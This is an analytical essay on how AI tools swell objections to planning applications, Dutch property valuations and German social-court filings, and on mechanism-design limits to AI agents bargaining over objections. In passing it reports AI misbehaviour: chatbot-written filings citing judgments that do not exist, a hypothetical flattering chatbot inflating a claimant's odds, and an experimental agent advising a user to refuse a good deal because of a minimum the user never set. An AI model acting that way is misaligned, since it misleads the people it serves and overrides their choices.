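A British developer who has bought all the land he needs usually still has to get planning permission from the council. Neighbours normally have 21 days to comment on his application. Since the end of 2025, they have been able to use a website called Objector, which analyses an application and ranks the possible objections by their likely impact. Out-Law News reports that if the website finds valid grounds, users can pay £45 for a set of letters, reports, speeches and videos. Other objectors use general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

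In The Negotiator's *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*, Objector co-founder Hannah George says that Objector "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford a planning consultant. The surveyors' magazine RICS Land Journal also argues that AI has narrowed the gap between residents and developers, who for years were the only ones with professional help. A resident whose cellar would flood may always have had a good objection but not known which policy to cite.

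It is unclear how much these tools have changed planning decisions. The most striking figure comes from a commentator's blog post, Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, which describes a single application for new homes in the Midlands that drew more than 500 objection emails. That application was probably unusual.

The number of objections to a planning application isn't supposed to matter. Planning Signal, a company that helps people follow and respond to applications, tells its users that fifty letters making the same irrelevant point carry less weight than one good argument. Councils also usually disregard the loss of a view or a fall in the value of a house. Someone who minds losing a view therefore has a reason to disguise that concern and object on other grounds, and a chatbot can search the council's policies for one that counts, such as traffic.

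The traffic argument may be sound, and the council has to judge only the argument. But using it to hide a concern about the view makes negotiation harder. If the developer pays for a new junction, the objector still loses the view and has no reason to stop objecting.

Suppose the developer has signed up all five owners at 15 each, leaving him a profit of 25, and each month of delay costs him 1. A neighbour whose objection could hold up permission for three months could get him to pay at most 3 to withdraw it, whereas the last owner to sign could have asked for up to 40. A second neighbour with the same objection adds little, since the council can consider both at one meeting, but the developer would have to pay separately for a second veto. If his loan will run out before the council decides, however, even a weak objection might stop the project.

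The council's workload grows with every email, though. An officer who spends ten minutes on each of 500 emails needs about 83 hours, or more than two working weeks. That may delay other people's applications as well as this one.

mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* describes planning as a zero-sum process, in which one side's success is the other's failure. mySociety, a British charity that builds websites for dealing with public bodies, argues that both sides then have a reason to send more and more material, and that cheaper writing just raises everyone's costs. It also warns against treating the number of letters as a measure of how strongly people feel, because AI makes that measure less reliable. When a letter took two evenings to write, sending one at least showed that the writer cared.

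### Dutch homeowners and the firms that objected for them

Schmitz and colleagues list Dutch property valuations among their more serious cases. Municipalities value every property each year for tax purposes, and owners can object. But *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), by the Waarderingskamer, the body that supervises the valuations, shows objections falling sharply nationwide.

| Year | Homes whose valuation drew an objection | Through no-cure-no-pay firms | All others |
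|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 685,000 | 305,000 | 380,000 |
| 2024 | 355,000 | 188,000 | 167,000 |
| 2025 | 286,000 | 154,000 | 132,000 |
| 2026 (early count) | 220,000 | 36,000 | 184,000 |

The last column is the total minus the objections from no-cure-no-pay firms, which charge homeowners nothing if the objection fails. These firms could collect compensation from the municipality when they won, so they had good reason to encourage as many objections as possible. The government then restricted what they could collect. The firms hardly advertised in early 2026, and the Waarderingskamer thinks this explains most of the latest fall in objections. It had expected objections to rise because home values had gone up by 10.6 per cent.

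AI may have had some effect on the number of objections. Objections that didn't come through these firms rose by 39 per cent between 2025 and 2026, and some of the homeowners who filed them may have used a chatbot instead of a firm. But others may have written their own letters, or objected because of the large rise in values. Objections filed without these firms had also fallen by about two thirds between 2023 and 2025, while chatbots were spreading.

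In this case, paying someone for each successful objection seems to have mattered more than making objections easier to write. The same could be true of land deals. If the company behind Ana's agent earned a share of whatever the agent got above the developer's first offer, the company would have a reason to make her hold out even if she had been happy with 15.

Most of the Dutch objections also failed. Homeowners challenged 3.3 per cent of home valuations in 2025, and municipalities changed fewer than 1 per cent of all home valuations as a result, so at most about three in ten objections succeeded.

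### What rose by 55 per cent?

Germany's social courts decide disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Schmitz and colleagues cite a report that some of these courts had 55 per cent more cases in 2025 and blamed most of the rise on AI. One court's own figures suggest that this number probably describes urgent applications rather than all cases. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of a court serving about 2.3 million people, gives these totals:

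| Cases filed in Duisburg | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 8,865 | 9,770 | +10.2% |
| Urgent applications | 705 | 1,080 | +53.2% |
| All cases | 9,570 | 10,850 | +13.4% |

An urgent application asks the court for a temporary decision, for example because someone can't pay the rent while waiting for a ruling on their benefits. The Duisburg court takes 1.65 months on average to deal with one, compared with almost 14 months for an ordinary claim. The court attributes the jump in urgent applications largely to AI. Many of the applicants had no lawyer, and the letters were often extremely long and cited judgments that didn't exist.

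There were other causes too. Urgent applications had been unusually rare in 2024, and the rise since 2021 was only 25 per cent. The court also mentions a run of disputes over support workers for children in nurseries. Most of these were urgent cases, and they began after a regional authority changed its approval practice. Across the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, ordinary claims rose by 9.3 per cent in 2025 but were still a quarter below their 2018 level, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

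In disputes over basic income support, urgent applications rose by 45 per cent while ordinary claims rose by only 1 per cent, which supports the court's explanation. If more people had been short of money or unhappy with their benefits, both kinds of case should have increased. A chatbot could produce this pattern by telling people that a faster procedure exists and then writing the application for them.

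The problem was still growing in late 2026. In August, the president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview with the newspaper taz that urgent applications written with AI could block the courts, and in November the justice ministers of the German states called for action. But when members of parliament asked about other branches of the courts, the federal government replied that it had no concrete evidence of a current rise in AI-written filings (Bundestag, 2026).

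Many of the people filing these cases may have been owed money, including some whose letters were full of invented judgments. About a third of the claims that ended in Duisburg in 2025 succeeded at least in part, though only 17 per cent did for basic income support. The court doesn't separate cases that involved AI. It says people use chatbots to overcome language barriers and because they can't find a specialist lawyer. Germany has about 1,600 lawyers who specialise in social law, compared with more than 11,000 in employment law.

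### Do objectors hold out for more?

In principle, AI could change the terms people accept even if they have no veto. Suppose a dismissed worker has a 30 per cent chance of winning £10,000 from her former employer at a hearing, and each side pays its own costs. Her expected winnings are £3,000. If a hearing would cost her £2,000 in time and fees, her reservation value, the least she would accept to settle, is £1,000. If the hearing would also cost the employer £2,000, he would pay up to £5,000 to avoid it. Any settlement between £1,000 and £5,000 leaves both better off.

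Now a chatbot does most of the work on her case and reduces her costs to £200, while its long letters raise the employer's costs to £3,000. She won't settle for less than £2,800, and the employer will pay up to £6,000. If they settle at the midpoint, she gets £4,400 instead of £3,000, although her case is no stronger.

A chatbot that flatters her could wipe out this gain. If it persuades her that her chance of winning is 70 per cent, she will refuse anything below £6,800, which is more than the employer will pay. The case will then go to a hearing, which leaves both of them worse off on average than a settlement would have. A more candid chatbot could help an overconfident worker to settle, as a good human lawyer does by telling clients when to take an offer. Pan and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for concern, since one of their agents advised its user to refuse a good deal because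 it fell short of a minimum that the user had never set.

Measuring this effect requires information about what people were offered and what they accepted. Schmitz and colleagues recorded how each surge came about, how large it was and how the government responded, but not how the disputes ended. Courts publish some outcomes. According to Medienservice Sachsen, 8,565 main cases in the social courts of the German state of Saxony ended without a ruling in 2025. Claimants withdrew 5,643 of them, the authorities conceded 1,403 and the two sides settled 576. The figures don't include which claimants used AI. Benefits cases also leave less to bargain over than disputes with employers, because the law largely fixes what a claimant should get.

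The Duisburg figures are weak evidence of greater persistence. Between 2022 and 2024, judges had to decide 32 to 34 per cent of the urgent cases that ended each year, and the rest ended in other ways, such as withdrawal. In 2025 the share rose to 41 per cent. Among ordinary claims, where the court reports no comparable surge from AI, the share that ended in a judgment stayed at about 6 per cent.

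People who rely on a chatbot may be less willing to withdraw a weak application than people with a lawyer. But the share was also 37 per cent in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The authorities may also have conceded fewer cases in 2025, or the new cases may have been the kind that usually needs a ruling. Applicants who pressed on to a decision did not necessarily refuse an offer, since they may never have received one.

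Employment tribunals would be a better place to look, because employers can offer any sum and claimants have to choose between the money and a hearing. Researchers could compare the best offer each claimant refused with what the tribunal later awarded, both for claimants who relied on a chatbot and for similar claimants who did not. Stories about people who refused good offers on a chatbot's advice can't answer the question alone. People overestimated their chances before chatbots existed, and an employer's lawyer may remember the claimants who refused but forget those who settled.

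### Fees, limits and more capacity

In 56 per cent of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, governments responded explicitly to the surge, usually with small measures such as guidance. In 14 cases they made submitting harder. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from commenting on an energy plan, and Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests. The German justice ministers are considering a "protective fee" for the social courts.

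Fees are quick to introduce and have reduced demand before, but they deter people with little money as well as people with weak cases. A €50 charge matters little to a company but a great deal to someone whose benefits have just stopped. The people in Duisburg who turned to a chatbot because they had no lawyer and spoke little German are among those a fee would be most likely to deter.

Refunding the fee to anyone who wins would help a little. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of success would then expect to lose €10 of the €50, while someone with a 10 per cent chance would expect to lose €45. But both would still have to find the €50 upfront. A flat fee also doesn't depend on how much an objector wants, unlike a charge for naming a high price.

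A limit on the number of submissions per person avoids charging the poor, but it doesn't stop someone from sending a single 4,000-page letter. It also requires checking who is submitting, which can exclude people without the right documents. Gentler measures ask people to edit what the chatbot gives them. The Welsh county of Ceredigion updated its complaints policy in response to AI, as Wallace reported in *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints* (2026). The British information regulator suggests that public bodies ask people to check that an AI-drafted request reflects what they need to know. Asking for this check doesn't exclude anyone, but people can ignore it.

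The alternative is to process submissions faster. In 21 of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, governments introduced AI tools of their own. Eichler's *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge* (2026) reports that the council is exploring tools for answering a dramatic rise in complaints. In planning, MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a government-funded pilot of a tool that helps officers summarise consultation responses. Another tool, PlanAssist, handles routine checks on householder applications. Larter and Thacker's *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (2026) reports that it has reduced assessment times by up to 58 per cent.

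Unlike fees, faster processing leaves little to gain from a nuisance objection while still letting a good one succeed. An objector without a veto has leverage mainly because answering takes time, and a council that answers in a week removes most of that leverage. But software may overlook what makes one letter different. A summary of 500 emails, nearly all about traffic, could easily leave out the one from a resident whose cellar will flood.

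Better procedures might also reduce the need for long letters. The German judges' association NRV (2026) points out that courts have to examine AI-written arguments carefully, which can make claimants wait longer. It proposes an assisted digital service for bringing cases to the social courts. A form that asked which decision the person disputes, and why, could give a judge the same information in one page that a chatbot gives in fifty. In planning, mySociety would go further and replace the exchange of objections with a process for working out "what everyone can live with".

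Schmitz and colleagues think governments can probably cope with most surges, but worry more about how they will do it. Redesigning a service can take years and often needs new laws, while an agency that already takes payments can introduce a fee almost at once. They therefore think it plausible that fees and similar barriers will again become the default response to a surge, and suggest that governments might avoid this by preparing in advance.

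## A proposal to let agents put a price on objections

Governments charge people for objecting, limit what they can submit, or try to answer them faster, but they rarely pay them to withdraw an objection. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines making such payments routine. Anyone who wanted to do something that bothered other people would have to pay a price set by those people's agents.

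In one of his examples, a child with asthma lives on a street. The family's agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to pass, and a delivery company's agent decides whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour goes into labour, all the agents along her route lower their prices so she can get to hospital. A ban, by contrast, would treat trivial and intolerable harms alike. The state would still assign initial rights, enforce the contracts and forbid some things at any price, such as creating a pandemic.

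The idea has some official backing. Obadia (2026), whom Krier thanks for comments, writes in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA that AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding people to deal with, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreements.

A harder case is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and needs every homeowner's agreement. If the prices they name add up to more than the site is worth to him, he doesn't build. Otherwise he pays them and builds. Krier adds safeguards against absurd prices. Homeowners can form a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the least they would accept and software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. People who keep naming very high prices lose voting weight or pay a tax on the price they name. Anyone who vetoes a project has to reimburse the people who would have gained from it.

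A truck can usually take another street, so a household that asks too much gets nothing, but the developer can't bypass a homeowner who refuses. Krier's proposal therefore looks strongest where the buyer has alternatives, and has to rely mostly on the safeguards where he has none.

### Does the club make people honest?

Krier argues that members of the club would do best to state their minimum price honestly. Overstating it might prevent the deal, and because all members receive the same price, "padding your number doesn't boost your check".

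This is true when sellers compete. Suppose the developer needed any three of ten plots and paid each of the three cheapest sellers the fourth-lowest asking price. None of the three could then raise their own payment by asking for more. But if the developer needs every plot and pays everyone the same price, that price must be at least the highest minimum anyone enters, so whoever enters it sets the price for everyone, including themselves.

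Take three owners whose true minimums are 10, 12 and 30. The site's value to the developer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 150, and he buys if it is worth at least three times the price. If the third owner enters r, and the other two are honest, his expected gain is

(r − 30) × (1 − 3r/150).

The first part is his gain from a sale, and the second is the chance of a sale. If he enters 30, the deal goes through 40 per cent of the time, but he gains nothing from it. The formula is highest at r = 40, where he has a 20 per cent chance of gaining 10.

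| | Third owner enters 30 | Third owner enters 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Total the developer must pay | 90 | 120 |
| Chance of a deal | 40% | 20% |
| First owner's expected gain | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Second owner's expected gain | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Third owner's expected gain | 0 | 2.0 |
| Developer's expected gain | 12.0 | 3.0 |

By exaggerating, the third owner gains 2 and costs the other three people 12.6 between them.

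He doesn't need to know what his neighbours entered, because his figure matters only if it is the highest, and in that case 40 is his best choice. An owner with a true minimum of c should enter (50 + c)/2, whatever the others do. Krier wanted honesty to be the best choice regardless of what others entered, but here padding is. If Ana and her four neighbours, who each have a cost of 10, formed a club to deal with this developer, the same reasoning would lead each of them to enter 20. The chance of a deal would fall from 67 to 33 per cent.

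Even an honest club would lose good deals. The three owners' costs total 52, but paying each of them 30 would cost 90, so any project worth between 52 and 90 fails. About a quarter of the projects this developer might propose fall in that range.

Paying each owner the figure they entered would avoid that waste, but would give all three a reason to overstate their costs. If each knew the others' costs and chose the best reply to their figures, each would add 24.5 to their own cost and the chance of a deal would be only 16 per cent. Kominers and Weyl trace this problem to the economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot, who argued in 1838 that separate monopolists selling parts of one product charge more in total than a merged firm would. A single owner with a cost of 52 would ask for 101 and sell 33 per cent of the time. The club could do as well if it negotiated as one seller, as Krier hopes, but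 it would first need to know its members' true minimums.

Membership is also voluntary. If the first two owners sell through the club for 12 each and the third stays out, a developer whose project is worth 100 has 76 left to offer him. The club could refuse to sell unless everyone joined, but then any owner could demand a payment for joining.

### Why cheaper talk isn't enough

A better-designed club might get more honesty from its members, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no design can solve the whole problem. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object. The ranges of possible values overlap, so neither person can be sure that a sale is worthwhile. Ideally, the object would change hands whenever the buyer values it more, neither person would expect to lose by taking part, and nobody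 else would have to put in money. No bargaining rules achieve all three when both people act in their own interest.

The proof covers every possible set of rules by using a shortcut called the revelation principle. For any set of rules, a trusted broker could ask both people for their true values, work out how each would have bargained, and carry out the result. If either person could gain by lying to the broker, they could also have gained by bargaining differently. So the proof only needs to consider brokers to whom people have no reason to lie.

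Such brokers are expensive. A broker can keep both people honest by paying the seller the buyer's value and charging the buyer the seller's value. Neither can improve their own price by lying, because it depends only on the value the other reports. But if a plot is worth 30 to the seller and 48 to the buyer, the seller receives 48, the buyer pays 30, and someone has to supply the missing 18, which is the entire gain from the deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that if both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a perfect scheme needs an average subsidy of at least 16.7 per negotiation, which is as much as the two people can expect to gain from trading.

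Without a subsidy, the best the buyer and seller can do in this example is to name a price each and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. The seller above would ask for 45 and the buyer would offer about 40, so they would miss a deal worth 18. In general, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. The deals they miss are the least valuable, so they still capture 84 per cent of the possible gains, and the loss may be tolerable when only two people are involved.

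Better communication can't remove an owner's incentive to overstate her minimum, because the broker in the proof already talks to both sides instantly and at no cost. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to lower the costs of finding out what people want, enforcing contracts and checking identities, which could make possible many deals that nobody would now bother to arrange. But agents may also make waiting easier. As Shahidi and colleagues point out, bargaining models usually assume that people want to finish because their time is scarce, whereas an agent can keep many negotiations going for months.

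*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes the same distinction in a different setting, modeling firms whose automation reduces demand for one another's products. Free negotiation doesn't solve their problem, because each firm still does better by automating, no matter what the others do. A confidential mediator has a similar limit. The forum post *LLMs as trusted mediators* points out that negotiators who reveal their true position make themselves vulnerable. A discreet language model could remove the fear of a leak, but an owner who trusted it completely would still have a reason to tell it 40.

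### More owners, fewer deals

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them. When these values are independent, the chance that the group agrees to a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. In one example, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the right answer.

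Suppose each owner's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and a project is worth 15 for each owner involved. With 20 owners, the average cost will almost certainly be close to 10, so the project is clearly worthwhile. But if the developer makes everyone the same offer, he can afford at most 15 each, and each owner has a 75 per cent chance of accepting that. The chance that all of them accept is 24 per cent with five owners and 0.3 per cent with 20.

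He could instead offer more to owners who say they need more. But an owner who claims 20 when her true cost is 10 adds only 10 to a bill of about 200, for a project worth 300. Her lie is very unlikely to stop the deal, so she has little reason to be honest, and the same is true of the other 19 owners.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, describe this as the general difficulty with reform, since people who would lose exaggerate their losses and people who would gain understate their gains. One of their examples is American oil fields, which are more efficient when run as a single operation than when each owner drills separately. The owners generally agreed about this, yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery, as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were still not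 fully unified.

These theorems have limits. If a seller's value can only be 10 or 40 and a buyer's can only be 0 or 30, a fixed price of 20 produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that two people can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. Ana might well take a certain 15 over a gamble on 35, but someone who doesn't know the street can't count on all five owners being so cautious.

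*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) applies the two-person theorem to negotiations over renovating buildings, and concludes that the question is "which property to relax, and at what price". The same question is useful for judging Krier's safeguards and their alternatives, because each has to give up some good deals, use someone else's money or leave some people worse off.

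### A price that nobody can influence

The simplest way to make people honest is to fix the price before they say anything. Suppose an appraiser prices each of the three plots at 30. Each owner decides whether 30 is enough, and the developer decides whether the site is worth 90. The third owner can't get 40 by asking for it, so he has no reason to exaggerate, and the chance of a deal returns to 40 per cent.

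The appraiser was lucky, however. At a price of 25, the third owner would always refuse and nobody would build. At 40, the developer would buy only 20 per cent of the time, as if the owner had padded his minimum. If the appraiser knew only that each owner's cost was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, half of the developer's possible projects would be worthwhile. The single price that produced the most deals, 37.5, would produce one about 11 per cent of the time.

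Rules that give people no reason to lie can also perform worse than rules under which people bluff. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example with values from 0 to 100, a fixed price of 50 captures 75 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 84 per cent when the buyer bids low, the seller asks high and they split the difference.

A developer could also keep owners from realising that they can hold out. Shahidi and colleagues mention Disney's anonymous purchases of the land for Walt Disney World, and agents could make it easier to hide a buyer's identity in this way. But Kominers and Weyl argue that if secret buying becomes common, sellers will suspect even ordinary buyers of assembling a site. Sellers throughout the market would then ask for more, harming people who were never part of a land assembly.

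### Taxing a high price

Under Krier's tax, people who name a higher price pay more. In one of his examples, a homeowner who tries to block a project by claiming that a house is worth $10 million has to pay tax on $10 million.

Suppose the third owner has to pay a fraction t of whatever price he enters, whether or not there is a deal. His best figure is then 40 − 25t. A tax of 10 per cent lowers it only to 37.5, and the tax must reach 40 per cent to lower it to his true minimum of 30. He then pays 12 in tax and gains nothing from a sale, so he is worse off than if the developer had never come. A tax high enough to make him enter his true minimum therefore removes the guarantee that nobody loses by taking part.

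No single tax rate makes every owner honest, either. An owner with a true minimum of 10 who expected to set the price would enter that figure only if the tax were 80 per cent. But at any rate above 40 per cent, the third owner would enter less than their true minimum of 30 and might have to sell at a loss.

A tax could still do some good without making people fully honest, as it did in the land experiment by DeSantis, McCarter and Winn.

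A tax on named prices is hardest on people who sincerely place a high value on what they own. If Ana's workshop is really at stake, her true minimum is 35, while her neighbours' is 10. An annual tax of 5 per cent would cost her 1.75 a year and them 0.5, though she is no more of a holdout than they are. If she can't afford it, she has to name a lower price and risk losing the workshop for less than it is worth to her. Reducing the voting weight of people who repeatedly name high prices has the same flaw, because sincere and feigned objectors can name the same price.

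Krier acknowledges that wealth affects what people are willing to accept, and suggests subsidised agents for people with low incomes. The subsidy would give Ana a better negotiator, but it wouldn't pay her tax.

### Making the objector pay

Charging people for a veto deals with holdouts more directly. If Ana blocks the original five-owner project, the developer loses his gain of 25 and her four neighbours lose 5 each, so under Krier's rule she would owe them 45 in total.

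| Ana's true cost | Her result if she signs for 15 | Her result if she vetoes | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5 | −45 | Signs |
| 35 | −20 | −45 | Signs at a loss |
| 65 | −50 | −45 | Vetoes and pays |

The rule produces the right decision each time. The project goes ahead when its total cost is 50 or 75 and stops when the cost is 105. But the rule does this by taking away Ana's right to refuse. With a cost of 35 she has to sell at a loss, and with a cost of 65 she has to pay 45 to keep what she already owns. The developer would also have less reason to make her a decent offer. If he offered her nothing, her veto would cost the others 60, so with a cost of 35 she would still sign.

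The rule also gives the other side a reason to exaggerate. Krier wants agents to represent people whom planning disputes usually overlook, such as tenants who would pay lower rents if more homes were built, and to add their losses to the bill. This corrects an imbalance, since those people seldom write to the council. But if they receive the money, each of them gains by claiming a larger loss.

Kominers and Weyl propose a more careful version. The buyer makes one offer for the whole site, which the owners divide in shares fixed beforehand. The sale goes through if the offer at least equals the sum of the owners' stated minimums. An owner whose statement changes the decision pays a tax equal to the harm that change does to the other owners. In the basic version, the money goes to a central authority, so the neighbours can't collect it by inflating their losses.

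Suppose the developer offers 60 to three owners whose true minimums are 10, 12 and 30. With equal shares, each would get 20. The third owner would lose 10, and he could stop the sale by claiming a minimum of 45. But he would then owe a tax of 18, the sum of the gains of 10 and 8 that the other two would miss. He does better by telling the truth and accepting the loss of 10. If his minimum really were 45, he would lose 25 from the sale and would rather pay 18 to stop it. Stopping it would also be the right decision, because the three minimums would total 67, more than the developer's offer.

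He would avoid the loss if the shares followed an assessment of each plot's value. He might then get 34 and his neighbours 12 and 14, so all three would gain. Kominers and Weyl prove that, under certain conditions, the scheme becomes fully efficient as the number of owners grows, the opposite of what happens under unanimity. But how well it protects each owner depends on how accurately the assessor estimates the shares, and assessors usually know little about sentimental value or the value of an unusual workshop.

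### Letting a large majority decide

Krier would settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by giving everyone an equal vote instead of letting money decide. He concedes that constant participation through agents "risks enabling digital NIMBYism at unprecedented scale", and that small groups might hold majorities hostage. He leaves the solution to future designers. One obvious option is to let a large majority bind everyone else, which makes agreement easier but gives up some protection.

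Government debt provides a well-tested precedent. A government that can't repay its bonds usually asks the holders to swap them for new ones worth less. Each holder would like to wait for full payment while the others accept the loss. Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro (2016), in *Efficiency and Property Rights in Land Assembly*, list debt restructuring alongside redevelopment as examples of the same holdout problem.

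Argentina's 2001 default shows how expensive such holdouts can be. Holders of about 93 per cent of the debt eventually accepted reduced terms. Some of those who refused sued in New York and won an order that barred Argentina from paying the holders who had agreed unless it also paid the holdouts. In 2016 the holdouts settled for far more than the other holders had accepted.

Most new sovereign bonds contain a collective action clause, which lets holders of a set share of the debt, commonly 75 per cent, accept new terms on behalf of all holders. *Bargaining collectively* (Bond and Eraslan, 2005) analyses negotiations of this kind, in which an offer must treat all members of a group equally and their vote binds them all.

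Whether bond issues vote separately or together matters as much as the percentage. Suppose a government owes 1 billion in ten equal bond issues. If each issue votes separately, an investor can block one of them by buying a little over 25 million of it. If all ten vote together, blocking takes more than 250 million. In Greece's 2012 restructuring, separate votes helped holdouts block the new terms for about half of the bonds issued under foreign law, and Greece paid those holdouts in full. Many bonds issued since 2014 allow votes to be pooled across issues.

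Agents could make blocking easier again. Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose agents form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and declare a collective price that is "non-negotiable". He intends this as a defence against a polluting factory, and it might be a good one, but owners who want a higher price could use the same commitment tactic just as quickly. A 75 per cent rule prevents a lone holdout from blocking a deal, but an agent that can recruit a quarter of the street overnight could still block it.

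Majority rule is also fairer to bondholders than to landowners. Two bonds from the same issue promise the same payments, so the same terms compensate their holders about equally, whereas landowners need different amounts to compensate them for their homes. Suppose two of the three owners can bind the third, and the developer makes a final offer of 12 each. The owners with minimums of 10 and 12 accept, and the third, whose minimum is 30, loses 18. The developer is willing to pay the total of 36 in 76 per cent of cases, nearly twice as often as when he had to pay 90. But in 11 per cent of cases, the site is worth between 36 and 52 to him, so the project goes ahead even though the site is worth more to its owners.

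Majority rules have also been used to assemble land. Kominers and Weyl cite the historian Hoffman, who argues that Britain industrialised before France largely because it required only four-fifths of owners to consent to combining land. Britain's lead surely had other causes too. Kominers and Weyl think voting schemes often both protect owners weakly and produce inefficient decisions. A vote counts the owners who object but doesn't measure how much they would lose, which Krier wanted prices to show.

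### Inferring what people value

Every scheme so far depends on what people say or how they vote, but an AI might work out their values without asking. Shahidi and colleagues describe an assistant that notices a home buyer repeatedly choosing houses with large windows near parks, and infers a taste for light and greenery that the buyer never mentioned. If a system could infer the three owners' minimums, it could offer them 11, 13 and 31. The developer would pay 55 in total, and the chance of a deal would rise to 63 per cent. None of the owners could get a better offer by lying, because the offers wouldn't depend on what they said.

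This would escape the impossibility theorems, which assume that people's values are private. Lehrer and Neeman note that when everyone's gains and losses are common knowledge, it isn't hard to design payments that leave everybody better off. Yudkowsky's proposal relied on the same assumption, since he imagined an AI that could see what people would really want.

Ordinary systems will make mistakes, though, and under a unanimity rule a single low offer can block the deal. If each offer has a 10 per cent chance of being too low, all 20 owners will accept only 12 per cent of the time. The system could add a safety margin to every offer, but then the developer could afford fewer projects.

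People will also learn what the system looks at. If Ana knows that it studies her behaviour, she can spend a month reading about dust damage, requesting quotes for air filters and complaining to the council about noise. Suppose this raises her inferred minimum from 10 to 34, and the offer she receives from 11 to 35. Pretending is then worth up to 24 to her, and an agent could do most of it for pennies.

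A reader commenting on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's site argued, much as mySociety did about letters, that some transaction costs are useful because people who bother to overcome them reveal what they really want. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond to cheap agents by making some actions costly again, for instance by charging for each post. An inference system could likewise rely on evidence that is expensive to fake, such as how much Ana spent on her workshop before anyone had heard of the project. This would probably stop many feigned objections, but it would also miss sincere ones from people who had never spent money on what they valued, such as a quiet street.

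Ana's own agent is likely to be the system that knows her best, and it is supposed to be on her side. Krier expects competition to produce loyal agents, since users can tune them freely and leave those that serve them badly. But in his bargaining club, a loyal agent that correctly inferred a minimum of 30 would enter 40. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn that people may choose agents less eager to agree than they are, setting off a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains from bargaining. People have always been able to pick stubborn delegates, but they can adjust an agent's preferences much more freely than a lawyer's.

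The club could therefore require its members to use an approved agent that enters exactly what it infers. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue for intervening when people choose their agents. In one invented example, a negotiator can add a tool that improves its bargaining position. When a platform bans the tool, the two sides' combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, although the side that would have used it is slightly worse off.

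Cryptographic methods, which Krier suggests for protecting privacy, might let each agent prove that it followed the club's rules without revealing its owner's minimum. But a proof that the agent entered the minimum it inferred can't show that the owner was honest with the agent. An owner who knows that the agent will accurately report what it infers has a strong incentive to convince it that his minimum is 40.

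Who controls the inference also matters. A developer who learned that Ana's minimum was 10 could offer her 10.01 and keep nearly all the surplus. This would produce many deals, but it would give Ana a good reason to hide her true preferences even if she had never thought of holding out. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar danger in hiring, where an employer might guess from a candidate's vitamin purchases that she is pregnant and offer her a lower salary. A neutral mediator could divide the surplus more evenly, if both sides trusted it with the information.

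Finally, the system could ask other people. Economists have shown that if people's private information is even slightly related, a planner can in theory use what each person believes about the others to make lying unprofitable. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that this works in large groups, because the planner would have to know what each person believes about every other person, and they expect that keeping track of this would usually take too much work to be practical. AI could make the record-keeping much easier. But under a unanimity rule, Ana's neighbours get their money only if she signs, so they may have a reason to understate how much the dust would bother her.
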